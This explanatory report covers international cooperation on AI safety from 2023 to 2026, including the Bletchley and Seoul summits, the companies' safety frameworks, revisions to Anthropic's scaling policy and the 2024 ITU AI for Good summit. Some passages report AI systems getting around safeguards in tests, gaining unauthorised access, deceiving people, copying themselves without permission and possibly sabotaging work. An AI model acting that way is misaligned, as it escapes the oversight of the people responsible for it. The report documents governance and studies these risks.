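# Intergovernmental cooperation on AI safety since the 2023 and 2024 summits, including the ITU AI for Good summit

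## What are the international AI summits, and what counts as cooperation?

At the international AI summits, governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the most capable AI systems and the dangers they may bring. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Seoul followed on 21 and 22 May 2024 and Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. New Delhi hosted the fourth from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Geneva is to host the next in 2027.

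Since Bletchley, governments have also discussed AI safety at the United Nations, in the G7, in groups that the United States and China lead, and in direct talks between those two countries. Some of these meetings produced little more than a joint statement. Others led to shared research, shared tests or promises with a deadline. None has yet led to binding international rules for the most capable models that include a way for countries to check each other's compliance.

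### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is no longer one in 2026. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Recent ones also act as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some writers prefer the term "advanced AI", which *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) defines slightly more broadly to include specialised systems that match the most powerful general-purpose models.

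Few countries can build such models. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But people use the models nearly everywhere, and the harm can fall on countries that had no part in making them.

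One way this happens is misuse, when a person deliberately uses a model to do damage. In the Paris Call of November 2026, governments and companies singled out cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). An attacker in one country can use a model from a second against a hospital in a third, and no single police force or regulator has authority over all three.

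AI systems can cause harm that nobody intended. An agent with access to a company's systems may delete records it should have kept, or a model may give dangerous medical advice. Many businesses build their products on the same few models, so a single fault can appear in dozens of countries at once.

Loss of control, the most disputed of the risks, means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they can no longer correct or stop. In September 2026, the leaders' joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) said that capable systems had recently got around safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Those incidents fall well short of a catastrophe, but they involve some of the behaviour that a catastrophic loss of control would. Analysts who spoke to ABC News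 for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that out-of-control AI would in theory threaten both the United States and China, but disagreed about how likely it is.

Countries are also unevenly prepared. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Many governments cannot test the models that foreign companies sell to their citizens, so they rely on tests by the company or another government.

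Competition gives governments another reason to act together but also makes it harder. A country that imposes strict rules alone puts its own developers at a disadvantage while those elsewhere carry on. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

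### Where governments meet

The government hosting each AI summit decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The series has no founding treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff. Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris summit, saw this looseness as a strength. They noted that hosts had brought together heads of state and company executives, and that each summit could serve as a deadline for promises made at the previous one. But the summits also depend heavily on the host's priorities and expertise. France, for example, added tracks on the future of work and on culture. In a July 2026 update, also titled *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal arrangements and an ad hoc secretariat, though it now had announced hosts through 2028.

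The Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the Geneva summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. At an online meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, Swiss officials said they were aiming to hold the summit in the second quarter of 2027 and that the United Arab Emirates and Japan had both shown interest in hosting later summits.

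The United Nations has open membership and takes its mandate from its members. All 193 member states may join the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created and which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include every member state alongside companies, civil society and academics. The UN also has a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The ITU sets technical standards and runs a yearly conference called AI for Good. Open membership gives countries with no AI industry of their own a say, but agreement is slow because governments want very different things. The Security Council, by contrast, has only fifteen members. It took up AI on 23 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic present.

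The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Its members can agree on a text more quickly than the UN's 193 member states can, but they do not include China. Its main work on advanced AI is the Hiroshima Process, which consists of a voluntary code of conduct for developers and a scheme for reporting on it.

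Other groups form around a single country. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths among its partners, and it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Safety is secondary in both. Pax Silica is chiefly about supply chains, and Chinese officials present their organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

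The United States and China also talk directly. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Finally, a few governments may write a text themselves and invite others to sign. Norway and Finland did this with their call for control of frontier models, and France did it with the Paris Call. Governments can keep signing for months. The Paris Call had the support of six governments on 9 November 2026 and, by Gill's count in Global Issues, seventeen states eleven days later.

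### Declarations, treaties, standards and tests

Nearly everything these forums have issued on frontier AI is a non-binding declaration or commitment, which creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. Governments like such texts because they can finish them in weeks and don't need a vote in parliament. A non-binding text may still embarrass a company that ignores it or supply the wording for a later law.

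A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Velasco and colleagues give the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments stopped producing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and credit part of its success to its clearly defined scope. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not provide for inspection of frontier models. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but it is the law of one bloc.

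A technical standard is an agreed specification of how to build, measure or label something. Engineers from companies and governments usually write it together. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it, but a legislature can make a voluntary standard mandatory by citing it in a law.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might measure how far a model gets when it tries to break into a practice computer network. They might also try many times to talk it into giving instructions it should refuse, a method called red-teaming. Results depend on the tester's methods and on how much access the developer allows, so two governments can test the same model and reach different conclusions. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that do this testing and study the risks.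 At the Seoul summit, the EU and ten countries agreed to link such institutes in a network, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, rather than taking its word for it. An evaluation can be part of verification, but only if the tester is independent and can be sure that the model it tests is the one the developer actually uses.

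### Main events, November 2023 to December 2026

More than half of the entries below are from 2026. The year's last special meeting on AI safety, held in Bridgetown, Barbados, closed with a call for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen four days earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

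| Date | Convener | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Park summit; first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul summit; sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| 29 May 2024 | ITU | AI Governance Day in Geneva, the day before the AI for Good summit opens |
| September 2024 | United Nations | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which promises a dialogue on AI |
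| November 2024 | United States | The network of AI safety institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France | Paris AI Action Summit, with a wider agenda |
| July 2025 | China | Premier Li Qiang proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution creates the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel |
| December 2025 | United States | Launch of Pax Silica |
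| 16–20 February 2026 | India | New Delhi summit; New Delhi Declaration |
| May 2026 | China and United States | Trump and Xi agree to government talks on AI |
| 15–17 June 2026 | France, for the G7 | Évian summit; leaders meet AI executives over a working lunch |
| 6–7 July 2026 | United Nations | First session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
| 7–10 July 2026 | ITU | AI for Good summit, in Geneva |
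| 17–20 July 2026 | China | World AI Conference in Shanghai |
| 21 September 2026 | Norway and Finland | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council | Meeting on AI and international security |
| Late September 2026 | United States and China | Washington summit; agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
| 9 November 2026 | France | Paris Call for AI safety and security |
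| 19 November 2026 | United States and China | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 23 November 2026 | Barbados and the UN | Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety |
| Mid-December 2026 (planned) | United States | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again |

### Five degrees of cooperation

The events in the table all count as cooperation in a loose sense. They differ in how much participants agree to do and how easily an outsider can tell whether they have done it. Cooperation on AI safety can be divided into five degrees based on these two differences.

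| Degree | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common wording | Governments sign the same description of a problem or principle | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |
| Common evidence | Governments commission and use one account of the science | The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit |
| Joint testing | Public bodies in several countries run the same evaluations and compare results | Test exercises by members of the network of AI safety institutes |
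| Specific promises | A named party says what it will do and by when | The Seoul commitments, under which companies were to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit |
| Binding rules with verification | States accept legal duties and let others check that they are meeting them | None for frontier AI; international nuclear inspections are an example from another field |

Agreeing on common wording can amount to very little cooperation. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, which changed nothing about how anyone builds or tests it. An appeal to spend more, like the one from Bridgetown, is also only wording until somebody names a sum and a date. The Seoul commitments went beyond wording because they named companies and set a deadline. After the deadline passed, a civil-society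 group could grade each of the sixteen signatories.

A single document may contain more than one degree of cooperation. Much of the Paris Call is common wording, but its signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and anyone will be able to check whether they do. Governments also don't have to go through the degrees in order. Two institutes can test a model together without their governments promising each other anything about what happens if it fails.

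A higher degree of cooperation does not guarantee less risk, either. The United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers, so a strict treaty without them would leave most frontier development untouched. A modest promise that both countries kept might reduce risk more.

Binding rules with verification have been requested but not adopted. The Norwegian and Finnish call, which 32 states and the European Commission supported by late November, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. At Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Gill had already told reporters of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". The US government may not want even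 that. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

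## What did governments and companies promise at Bletchley and Seoul, and have they kept it?

Governments have mostly kept the promises they made at the first two summits, partly because they made few promises they could break. AI companies promised more. At Seoul, sixteen agreed to publish their rules for severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Ten later published such rules. One panel of reviewers judged that four of the largest companies have since weakened or dropped the promise to hold models back.

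### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

Some of the risks the signatories listed were already familiar, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and deceptive content. They tied others, namely deliberate misuse and loss of control, to frontier AI. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier models could amplify disinformation. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that nobody fully understood what such models could do.

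In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They also backed an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. No government promised to pass a law, test a particular model or keep one off the market. The governments said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

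By that measure, governments did what they said they would. They met again in Seoul and backed an international scientific report, and several set up institutes to test models.

A smaller group went further on testing. On 2 November 2023, leaders from ten countries and the EU met executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other developers and recognised the importance of working together, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this group. The first visible shortfall was in testing before release. Four major developers had agreed to allow it, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute pre-release access to their models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

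### Three government texts from Seoul

Leaders adopted two texts on 21 May 2024, and ministers adopted a third the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces all three.

The Seoul Declaration came from the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU. The same eleven parties had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. In Seoul they described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", a wider agenda than Bletchley's. They also supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, and called for national rules that can work alongside each other. They mentioned the company promises only to "note" them. No government undertook to check whether the companies kept those promises, so a civil-society group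 did the checking.

The Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the declaration and backed by the same eleven, covers the science of AI safety. It lists steps that governments "may" take, such as sharing information about what models can do, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. Its firmest part is a shared ambition to create an international network for this work. The eleven acted on this quickly, and the network of AI safety institutes first met six months later.

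The Seoul Ministerial Statement had the most signatories, with 27 countries and the EU, and the most detail about risk. Ministers described two ways a model could pose a severe risk. It could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which such risks become severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the closest states came to setting themselves a deadline. Companies still write the thresholds in use today, even where a law now requires them to have some.

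China joined none of the three. The law firm Freshfields noted its absence from the ministerial statement at the time, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Brazil and Ireland had also been at Bletchley and did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The most detailed description of severe risk that governments had yet agreed on therefore lacked the signature of China, which has the second-largest share of AI computing power. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign the separate promises that developers made at the same summit.

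### The companies' commitments, clause by clause

The UK and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Each participating company agreed to show how it was meeting them by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which risks the company tests for, which levels of risk it will not accept, and what it does when a model nears those levels. The commitments' eight clauses, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leave much to each company's judgment.

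| Clause | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | To assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | When earlier assessment is appropriate, and which outside test results to consider |
| II. Thresholds | To set the levels at which severe risk would be intolerable, explain them with examples, and track how close a model is | The levels themselves, with input from "trusted actors" |
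| III. Mitigations | To explain how it will keep risk within those levels, including by protecting unreleased models from theft | Which measures to use |
| IV. Action at a threshold | To continue only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme to stop | How large the remaining risk is |
| V. Improvement | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to spend |
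| VI. Internal governance | To assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | What counts as sufficient |
| VII. Transparency | To report publicly on how it is carrying out clauses I to VI, and share further detail with its home government | What is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII. Outside involvement | To explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its risks and its compliance | Whether to involve them |

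Clauses II to IV build on one another. Suppose a company decides that releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon would be intolerable without strong safeguards. It then has to test its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company applies the safeguards it has described and estimates how much risk remains. It may go ahead only if that risk is below the company's threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk below that threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

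The companies also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a threshold too vague for anyone to apply does not meet the commitment. They can change their approach over time if they publicly explain the change and their reasons, but the text makes no exception for a company that fears losing ground to a rival.

### Who signed, and who published a framework

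Four more companies have joined the original sixteen, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The table combines METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks with its earlier list of companies that had none, from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Asterisks mark companies that joined after the summit.

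| Home country | Published a framework for severe risks | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Magic\*, Nvidia\* | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| France | | Mistral AI |
| China | | Zhipu AI, 01.AI\*, MiniMax\* |

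IBM and Samsung partly kept their promises. IBM summarised its existing practices without setting out how it would handle severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign.

The best-known check on whether companies met the deadline is the Seoul Commitment Tracker from The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies. ITU summarises its result as six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six not compliant. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic received the highest letter grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

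A company could evidently be "fully compliant" and still earn a mediocre grade, because the tracker covers both whether a framework contains the promised parts and how good those parts are. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are one campaigning group's reading of public documents days after the deadline, and they don't measure whether a company followed its framework when it next had a model to release.

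### What the frameworks contain

METR's comparison of the twelve published frameworks records which elements each one includes, several of which correspond closely to the Seoul clauses. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, and eleven covered the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a model. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting a planned deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both kinds of halting condition, and Cohere had neither.

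These counts probably understate compliance on some points and overstate it on others. The Seoul text allows a threshold based on estimated risk instead of capability, so Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, which lacked capability thresholds, did not necessarily break clause II. But METR counted an element as present even when the wording was not firm. xAI, for example, described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

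Companies' frameworks can also set different tests for the same type of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a model needs safeguards before release. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat, requires safeguards even during development. Meta instead asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This difference could matter a lot because a company may argue that its model no longer enables anything unique once several rival models offer the same dangerous help, while OpenAI's point of comparison stays fixed at 2021.

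Companies' disclosure has also been uneven. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they disclose, OpenAI and Meta fell from the top two places in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025 among the six companies scored every year. Anthropic rose from fifth to second. The index is only indirect evidence about the Seoul promise, because much of it concerns matters that clause VII does not cover, such as training data. But the companies had also agreed to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model.

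It is harder for outsiders to see whether a company follows its framework, and some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse is more serious, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, though Anthropic judged the risk from it to be low. No other signatory's framework required it to publish such a list of lapses, so when a company reports none, outsiders can't easily tell whether it complied.

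### The weakening of the promise to stop

In the most recent broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They gave Anthropic a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels, and called this "moving the goalposts".

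There are reasons to treat the letter grades with care. The institute campaigns, and its reviewers included prominent researchers who share its concern about catastrophic risk. They worked mainly from public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' judgement, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

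Anthropic's rewrite is the best documented. Its first policy, from September 2023, required specified safeguards before it trained or deployed models beyond certain capability levels, and implied that it would pause if they were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that implication. Anthropic (2026) argued that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND study that found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

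Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer stops, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, found that the old promise to pause had been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version, published five months after Seoul, widened this to any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund concluded that all of the company's commitments were therefore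 conditional in principle. Many people had still read the pause as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

The two researchers disliked the change at first but, on balance, came to accept it. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in its policy a promise it would not follow. They also valued Anthropic's additions, which were a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But the blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had simply broken its commitments, and that some now regarded all such promises as worthless.

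Sixteen companies from six countries made the Seoul commitments together, but this did not ease the fear of stopping alone while competitors continued. No signatory could be confident that the others would stop, and neither host government had undertaken to check whether they did. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example to lower their own commitments without adding anything in return.

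### One threshold from definition to consequence

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and development shows how much can change between defining a threshold and acting on it. The threshold addresses the danger that AI systems could speed up the building of better AI systems, so that every other risk arrives sooner than anyone has prepared for.

In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" setting out the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. A model would reach the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

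On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower level. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the lower level, and with it the commitment to write an affirmative case. It left only a recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the higher level.

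Not all outsiders accepted the reasoning behind the release. Anthropic had argued in its first risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which saw some non-public material, concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR was criticizing the argument, not finding that the model was dangerous.

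By July 2026 the definition was considerably longer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

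Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a single year. This is much harder to achieve than doubling each researcher's output, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results.

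On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what current models had done (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not meet the threshold by itself but called that judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the prospectus statement was about the direction of the company's research.

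Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, complete records of important AI development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards. It also calls for risk reports on all this, reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic must delay only if it has or is about to have a model past the threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. It can choose to pause in other circumstances, and the policy commits it to "strongly consider" doing so.

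Whether this breaks the Seoul promise is debatable, but Anthropic has kept the part about openness much better than the part about stopping. It explained its changes in public, as the commitments require. It could also argue that its new threshold marks a point for greater care and was never meant to be the level of intolerable risk that clause II describes. But then its framework no longer has a clear level of that kind for this danger, so clause IV cannot be applied.

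### Companies marking their own work, and the move into law

Throughout that sequence, Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it, decided when it had been reached and chose the consequences. Williams and Freund compared this to a student grading their own homework. They noted that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic has acknowledged that the tests are often inconclusive. Its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high.

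Defenders answer that the commitments gave companies and governments a common structure for safety frameworks. Every framework can have thresholds, safeguards and a procedure for what happens next, so outsiders can compare them. One result is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers against 65 criteria. Lawmakers could then make the same structure a legal requirement.

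The Seoul summit spread this form of commitment, which already existed in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he and METR developed the idea that year to make developers treat safeguards as urgent. A UK government paper from the same year described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards at each, and being ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. METR had three frameworks to study when it first compared them in August 2024, and it listed twelve by early 2025. Neither California nor New York had passed its law by then, so the Paris deadline is a likely reason for much of the increase.

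Later law closely resembles the Seoul commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. According to the passages METR quotes, the framework must cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights. These correspond to clauses I to III and VIII of the Seoul text. The EU's code of practice, which gives practical detail to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Signatories must also ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable, which brings the code closer to clause IV.

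New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). California already requires incident reports within 15 days. No company faced a fine for missing the Seoul deadline, so the RAISE Act's fines make enforcement stronger.

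This influence came through national and regional lawmakers, though, not through any agreement between the states that met in Seoul. The laws also leave the central judgment to developers. California requires a developer to have thresholds and to comply with its own framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds, and a company that writes a weaker framework has less to comply with. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing that document.

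Laws can reduce companies' reliance on self-assessment by requiring outside checks. Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

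## What did the ITU AI for Good summit of 2024 contribute?

The AI for Good summit of May 2024 brought in many countries that had not taken part in Bletchley or Seoul, and it started joint work on standards for recognising AI-generated images, video and sound. It did little about frontier AI. Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva, and the only public session devoted to AI safety lasted half an hour. The most useful material on severe risks came from outside experts, who explained in briefing notes why governments could not yet enforce many of the rules they were writing.

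### Three days in Geneva

The ITU has run AI for Good since 2017, mainly to promote uses of AI that help countries meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 that include ending hunger and improving health. Industry sponsors pay for most of it, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2024).

In 2024 the ITU added an AI Governance Day to the start of the event. It took place on 29 May, eight days after the Seoul summit opened, and the ITU's *AI Governance Day 2024 Report* (2024) describes it. The summit followed on 30 and 31 May. The Swiss government co-convened the summit and more than 40 UN agencies helped to organise it, according to the *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024) by the ITU and the consultancy Deloitte.

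Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General, said on the first day that the risks of AI, more than its benefits, kept people awake at night, but the next two days were mostly about benefits. A Paralympic tennis player spoke about an exoskeleton that had let her walk again after 16 years, and a patient who could not speak addressed the audience through a headband that turned electrical signals from his body into words. Start-ups also competed for a prize. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Summit Discusses Moving from Wow to How on AI*, describes the summit's aims as finding practical uses of AI, speeding up progress on the UN's goals and spreading solutions that work.

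Published attendance figures differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. In mid-May, ITU (2024) expected 2,500 people in Geneva, the same number as in 2023, but about twice as many came.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 200 | People at the closed morning of AI Governance Day |
| 2,500 | People the ITU expected in Geneva |
| More than 5,000 | People who attended in person |
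| 147 | Countries "in attendance" |
| More than 700 | Speakers over the three days |
| 27,000 to 35,000 | Members of the ITU's online AI for Good network, whether or not they attended |

The online figure rose from 27,000 in early May to 35,000 in the snapshot, while the number of countries in the network fell from more than 180 to 103. The ITU gave no reason for the fall. In its count of 147 countries in Geneva, a country could be included because a company or university there had sent someone. Even so, the range of countries was much wider than in the summit series, where the Seoul text with the most signatories had the support of 27 countries and the EU.

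### The closed morning

The 200 people at the morning session had received an invitation or bought a "Leaders Pass". They met under the Chatham House Rule, which let them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Robert Trager, an Oxford professor who works on AI governance, moderated the day. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, helped him in the morning. About two weeks earlier, the ITU had sent participants briefing notes prepared with independent experts.

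Seven speakers opened the discussion, including officials from Guinea, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The ITU's summary of this panel contains some of the day's strongest language about frontier AI, though it does not attribute the points to anyone. One point was that AI might surpass human intelligence, so developers needed ways to keep control of such systems before deploying them widely. Others were that companies racing for market share were cutting corners, that developers should have to prove a system safe before releasing it, and that existing national and international policies were inadequate.

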